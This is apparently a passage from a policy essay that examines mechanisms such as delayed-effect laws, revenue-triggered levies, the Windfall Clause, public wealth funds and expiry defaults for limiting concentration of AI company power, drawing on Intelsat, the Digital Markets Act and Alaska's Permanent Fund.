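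Intelsat was an international organisation that owned and ran a worldwide network of communications satellites. In the early 1960s the United States was far ahead in the technology and could have built a network alone. It wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the space race, and it also wanted the network to reach poorer countries, which a private American monopoly would probably have neglected. It therefore reached an interim agreement in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia:

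1. Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the network. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%.
2. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European support.
3. If members could not agree within 60 days on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, so European members could not block a decision forever.
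4. The United States had to convene a conference on permanent terms, and all members could take part in setting them.

Talks on the permanent terms began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American share of the vote at 40%, however much Americans used the network. The United States, the strongest member, thus gave up its majority under an agreement it had signed when it was even stronger. COMSAT, the American company that managed the system, also had to hand over management by 1979.

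Forethought explains that American negotiators expected their technological lead to shrink. They cared most about the early decisions, especially what kind of satellite to build, and were willing to give up later influence to control them. They also tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. The interim terms stayed in force until members agreed on new ones, so delay helped the United States.

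Intelsat's weaker members could rely on a promise of better terms because they expected their bargaining power to grow, which is the reverse of the commitment problem that Acemoglu and Robinson describe. Workers whom AI might replace have reason to expect theirs to shrink, so they should be wary of any deal that gives companies control now and postpones the workers' share. The Netherlands and Taiwan have leverage today because nobody can easily replace their chip-making companies. They too would do better to get lasting terms before the United States builds its own supply. Forethought accepts that the United States might refuse an Intelsat-style bargain if it expected its lead in AI to grow.

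Intelsat's later history is less encouraging. From the 1970s it lost business to national and regional satellites, and then to fibre-optic cables. Its rules against charging different prices in different countries had kept prices down in poorer ones. But after the Cold War the United States had less reason to court those countries, richer members withdrew their support, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Being able to change its voting rules did not protect Intelsat's public purpose once the United States, its main sponsor, lost interest.

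Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws heavily on Intelsat and tries to avoid locking in major decisions. But the project it favours would have a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice. If whoever ran the interim project gained a decisive lead, the other members might be unable to make it hold the conference to set permanent terms.

### Delayed effect

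In *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, Vermeule (2001) looks for real laws that work like Rawls's veil of ignorance. Politicians know who they are, but a law can still leave them unsure who will gain from a decision, for example by delaying its effect long enough that they can't easily predict their own interests.

His clearest example is the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, which says that a change in congressional pay cannot take effect until after the next House election. Without this rule, a congressman who expected to lose his seat would have good reason to vote for an immediate raise, but under it the raise would go to the rival who might replace him.

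A legislature could use the same method for AI by passing a limit in 2027 that takes effect in 2032. The owners of today's leading company cannot be sure it will still lead in 2032, so they might welcome a rule that would restrain whichever company leads then. Delay also gives companies less reason to fight a law. A company that discounts future costs at 20% a year would treat a $10 billion cost ten years away like a cost of $1.6 billion today.

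Owners as a group are much less uncertain about their future position. The founder of an AI company may not know whether it will dominate its market in 2032, but she can be fairly sure she will still be rich. Delay should therefore help antitrust rules pass more than it helps taxes on great wealth.

Vermeule is sceptical about how far legislators can take this approach. If every law took effect ten years after it passed, the country would always live under laws passed by legislators who knew much less about current conditions. Removing self-interest also removes a reason to act, so legislatures might do less. People who discount the future heavily may also ignore distant uncertainty and choose whatever suits them now.

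Delay also gives opponents time to undo the law. In 2010 Congress passed a 40% tax on the most expensive employer health plans, to start in 2018. It postponed the tax to 2020, then to 2022, and repealed it in 2019, before it took effect. Employers and unions opposed the tax. Because they knew from the start which plans it would hit, the delay gave them no reason to be impartial, and they had years to organise against it.

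Passing a rule early nevertheless has a legal advantage. Vermeule notes that the US Supreme Court has struck down some retroactive economic laws for taking property unfairly. A company that grows large after a limit becomes law cannot easily claim that the limit is retroactive.

### Thresholds in the Digital Markets Act

A trigger rule takes effect when a measurement passes a threshold, without a new vote in the legislature. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the presumption that a company is a "gatekeeper" works in this way:

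1. The company has had at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU revenue for three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the past year, and offers the same service in at least three member states.
2. The service, such as a search engine or an app store, has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.
3. The company reports this to the European Commission, which normally decides within 45 working days whether to designate it a gatekeeper.
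4. The company can argue that it is not a gatekeeper despite the numbers. If it loses, it has six months to comply with the rules.

The Commission can also impose some of the act's obligations early if a market investigation finds that a company will soon have an entrenched and durable position. This provision is close to what the institutions-first camp wants, but it depends on a forecast that the company can dispute. The first six companies that the Commission designated, including Alphabet, Apple and Meta, were already very large.

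Companies have tested the act's definitions. Apple argued that Safari was really three browsers, for phones, tablets and computers, which would have kept some of them below the user threshold. The Commission rejected this, and the act forbids companies to split up a service to avoid the thresholds. A larger gap is that the act applies only to listed kinds of service, which include virtual assistants and cloud computing but not AI models as such, because legislators wrote the list before those models became important.

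### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose a trigger that companies would accept by contract. A company would promise to give away part of its profits if they became very large compared with world output:

| Company's profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this band that it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
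| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in a year when world output is $268 trillion. It gives away none of the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. In total, it gives away about $488 billion, or almost a tenth of its profits.

The case for asking early is that the promise costs a company little while windfall profits seem unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues expect companies to become less willing to sign once they have a clear prospect of a windfall. They include the small 1% payments partly because a company that has already been paying will find it harder to claim later that it never meant to be legally bound.

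The threshold is very high, however. At today's world output of about $120 trillion, a company with a yearly profit of $1 trillion would owe only $8.8 billion. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause takes effect only after AI has caused extreme concentration, and asks whether policy could prevent that concentration instead.

By then the company might also be strong enough to break its promise. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company with windfall profits would be among the most powerful organisations in the world and could defeat lawsuits, find loopholes or bribe officials. The clause would also give the public no control over AI. As a voluntary contract, it is not a democratic safeguard, though a legislature could write the same thresholds into a tax.

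OpenAI's history shows how such promises can weaken. Its for-profit arm once capped early investors' returns at 100 times their investment, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite as a similar model. OpenAI dropped the cap when it reorganised in 2025, when it was already one of the world's most valuable private companies.

### A levy that starts by itself

A tax could use a much lower threshold than the Windfall Clause. Suppose Congress now passes a 5% levy on any AI company's yearly revenue above 0.5% of US GDP. With GDP at about $31 trillion, the threshold is about $155 billion. A company with revenue of $62 billion, or 0.2% of GDP, would owe nothing. That is slightly less than Anthropic's annual revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026.

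If its revenue doubles each year relative to GDP, the time until the levy starts is

ln(0.5 / 0.2) / ln(2) = 1.3 years

Nobody has to vote again in those 1.3 years. If legislators instead proposed the levy only when the company reached 0.5%, and took 3.2 years to bring it into force, as the EU did with the Digital Markets Act, the company's revenue would by then be 4.6% of GDP. (Growth would probably slow before that, but the company would still be much larger than when legislators started.)

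However, Congress has to pass the levy first. If that took two years, the company would already be at 0.8% of GDP when the law passed. The trigger helps only if legislators act while the company is small, or while its owners doubt it will ever reach the threshold.

A slower-growing company also leaves more time for repeal. Suppose that there is a 10% chance each year that Congress repeals the levy before it starts:

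| Yearly growth of revenue relative to GDP | Years until the levy starts | Chance that the levy survives until then |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.1 | 65% |
| 50% | 2.3 | 79% |
| 100% | 1.3 | 87% |
| 200% | 0.8 | 92% |

The risk of repeal would probably rise as the company approached the threshold, since a tax that will cost billions next year is more worth fighting than one that may never apply. An ordinary law cannot prevent its own repeal. The Yale Law Journal's summary of a 2002 essay by Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule cites the American constitutional principle that one legislature may not bind its successors.

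Foreign governments can press for repeal too. Canada passed a tax on the revenue of large digital companies in 2024. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and Canada gave up the tax the day before the first payments were due.

#### Splitting the company

If the company reaches 0.8% of GDP, it owes 5% of $93 billion, or about $4.7 billion, but it owes nothing if it splits into two companies of 0.4% each. Congress can prevent the simplest version of this split by counting all companies under common control as one, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a similar rule for subsidiaries. The company could respond by giving its shareholders separate shares in each half, so that neither half controls the other.

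That would prevent the levy from raising revenue, but it might still reduce concentration. If the two halves had different managers and competed for customers, the levy would achieve some of what an antitrust case could. If the same founders kept most of the votes in both, little would change, so the law should take into account who holds the votes as well as who receives the profits.

#### Moving abroad

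A company that moved its headquarters and patents abroad would still owe a levy on its sales to American customers. With such a levy, the threshold should also count only those sales. If a small country did the same, a company might leave that market rather than pay.

#### Redefining revenue

The definition of revenue may be the hardest part to defend. Suppose a company sells AI services worth 0.6% of GDP through cloud providers, which keep a fifth of the money. The company is above the threshold if it counts everything customers pay, but if it counts only what it receives, its revenue is 0.48% of GDP and it owes nothing.

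The law also has to define an AI company. Amazon and Walmart already have revenue of more than 2% of US GDP, so a levy on all large companies would apply to retailers immediately. A levy on "AI revenue" alone would cover a company that sells access to models but might miss most of what AI adds to Google's advertising business. The definition in the tax code could therefore matter more than the 0.5% threshold, and few voters would notice if Congress changed it.

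A levy on companies also does not tax existing fortunes. Writing in Mint in 2026, the economist Kaushik Basu called for a special tax on the wealth of the super-rich, with the proceeds going to people on lower incomes. Such a tax would take effect without a trigger, but it would face the owners' full opposition from the start.

### Early public ownership

A government can also claim part of an industry's income before the industry becomes rich, as Alaska did with oil. In 1969 the state sold drilling rights for $900 million and spent the money within a few years, which persuaded many residents that the state should save some of the next windfall. In November 1976, seven months before the trans-Alaska pipeline opened, voters amended the state constitution by about two to one to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income goes into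 the fund, and legislators may spend the investment earnings but not the principal. Norway's fund, by contrast, received its first money 25 years after production began.

Alaska began paying every eligible resident a yearly dividend in 1982, starting with $1,000. But the constitution protects only the fund's principal, while an ordinary law sets the dividend, which makes it easier to change. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. The Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto, and politicians have argued over the amount almost every year since. The constitutional protection has lasted for half a century, and the fund held more than $80 billion in 2025, but the dividend is smaller than its formula would have made it.

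The oil industry remained involved in Alaskan politics after the fund was created. In 2007 the head of VECO, an oil-services company, pleaded guilty to bribing Alaskan legislators, who had been debating an oil tax. Alaska also abolished its personal income tax in 1980, which made it rely even more on oil. A public share of the income can make citizens richer while leaving the state dependent on the companies that produce it.

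OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund for AI in 2026. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt AI, and pay returns to citizens, but the proposal did not specify where the initial money would come from. In 2025, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" that AI companies would pay into to support workers and infrastructure, which is closer to a levy than to public ownership. Neither proposal has become law.

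Buying early could save the public a lot of money. A 2% stake in Anthropic would have cost about $1.2 billion when investors valued the company at $61.5 billion, and about $22 billion at the price of its November 2026 share sale. But officials would have had to choose Anthropic over companies that later failed. A fund that bought small stakes in many companies would carry less risk but gain less from the winner. The government could instead ask for shares in return for land, electricity connections or research grants, but only while companies still need them.

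Public ownership can also increase the power of the head of government. In August 2025 the Trump administration bought about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants the government had already awarded the company. Congress did not vote on the purchase, and citizens receive no dividend from it. Even an independent fund that paid everyone equally would create a conflict of interest, because voters who received a yearly cheque from AI profits might oppose an antitrust case that would reduce it.

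### Easy to correct, easy to destroy

With all these designs, if legislators can easily repeal a safeguard, powerful owners can get them to do so, but if repeal is hard, the country has to live with any mistakes in the safeguard. Alaska's constitution protects savings for future residents, while California's Proposition 42 uses the state constitution to protect large fortunes from a wealth tax. Carvalho begins his essay with Edmund Burke's remark that a state with no means of change has no means of preserving itself, which is a fair warning against making every safeguard permanent.

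The best choice depends on how likely the safeguard is to be a mistake, and on how well the procedure for repeal separates good reasons from bad ones. As an invented example, suppose that a useful safeguard is worth 100 if it survives, and that a mistaken one costs 100 if it survives:

| Rule for repeal | Useful safeguards repealed | Mistaken safeguards repealed | Average value if 10% are mistakes | If 30% are | If 70% are |
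|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, at once | 60% | 90% | 35 | 25 | 5 |
| Simple majority, effective after an election | 25% | 70% | 65 | 44 | 2 |
| Constitutional amendment | 10% | 20% | 73 | 39 | −29 |

Strong protection from repeal is best for a safeguard that is very unlikely to be a mistake, such as a rule that companies must disclose their political spending. Easy repeal is best for one that will probably turn out badly, though legislators should hesitate to pass it at all. For safeguards between these extremes, the best rule delays repeal until voters have had a chance to react.

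The middle option uses the timing rule of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment. A legislature could vote to end the AI levy, but the repeal would take effect only after the next election, and new members could cancel it first. This would help little if owners could also decide the election, or if voters ignored the repeal. In the United States, the delay would probably need a constitutional amendment, because a later Congress could otherwise repeal the levy and the delay in one law.

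Such a procedure also needs someone who can judge whether a repeal is justified. Vermeule points out that later decision-makers often know more about current conditions, so outsiders find it hard to tell an honest correction from a selfish one. A company that wanted to end the levy would say the levy was slowing innovation, and it might be right. If an independent body published its own estimate of that effect before the vote, voters would have better evidence than the company's figures.

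### Who benefits when nothing passes

What happens on the expiry date may matter more than how hard the safeguard is to repeal, because whoever wants to keep an expiring rule needs a new law, while opponents only have to block it. That burden falls on the company if a corporate privilege expires, and on the public if a restriction on the company expires.

The difference can be large when a bill can fail at many points. Suppose a law needs the House, the Senate and the president, and a company has a 60% chance of winning over each, independently. It then has a 22% chance of renewing a privilege, because it needs all three, and a 94% chance of stopping the renewal of a restriction, because it needs only one. In reality the three often move together, especially when one party controls them all, so the gap would be smaller.

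| Measure | What happens if nobody passes a new law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Second Bank's charter | The privilege ends | It ended in 1836, although both houses had voted to renew it |
| East India Company's monopoly | The privilege ends | Parliament renewed the charter but removed the monopoly in stages |
| Tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 | The lower taxes end | Congress made most of them permanent |
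| Superfund taxes on oil and chemicals | The taxes end | They lapsed in 1995 and returned only in 2022 and 2023 |

The Superfund taxes, which paid for cleaning up toxic waste, are a close parallel to a temporary AI levy. The authority to collect them ran out at the end of 1995 and Congress did not renew it, so oil and chemical companies did not have to win a vote to repeal the taxes. For more than 25 years afterwards, the clean-up programme relied increasingly on general taxpayers.

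Shorter terms make the choice of default even more important. If a measure has an 80% chance of being renewed each time it expires, it has about an 11% chance of lasting through ten renewals, whether it is a corporate privilege or a restriction the public wants to keep. Frequent expiry dates are therefore useful for limiting corporate privileges but poorly suited to lasting safeguards.

The tax cuts show that a default in the public's favour is not always enough. If Congress had let them all expire, the government would have collected more from the rich. But millions of people on ordinary incomes would have paid more too, and few politicians were willing to accept that. AI companies could gain the same protection if hospitals, banks and government offices came to rely on them. A legislature would then be very unlikely to let a company's licence to operate expire, even if the law made expiry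 the default.

A government could more credibly let a narrower privilege expire. In 1813 Parliament ended the East India Company's monopoly on trade with India but allowed the company to keep trading and governing there, so customers and officials did not lose a service overnight. Governments could similarly set three-year limits on the tax breaks, cheap public land and regulatory exemptions that they give to data centres. A company could keep operating after a privilege expired, but would have to win a public vote in the legislature to get it back.
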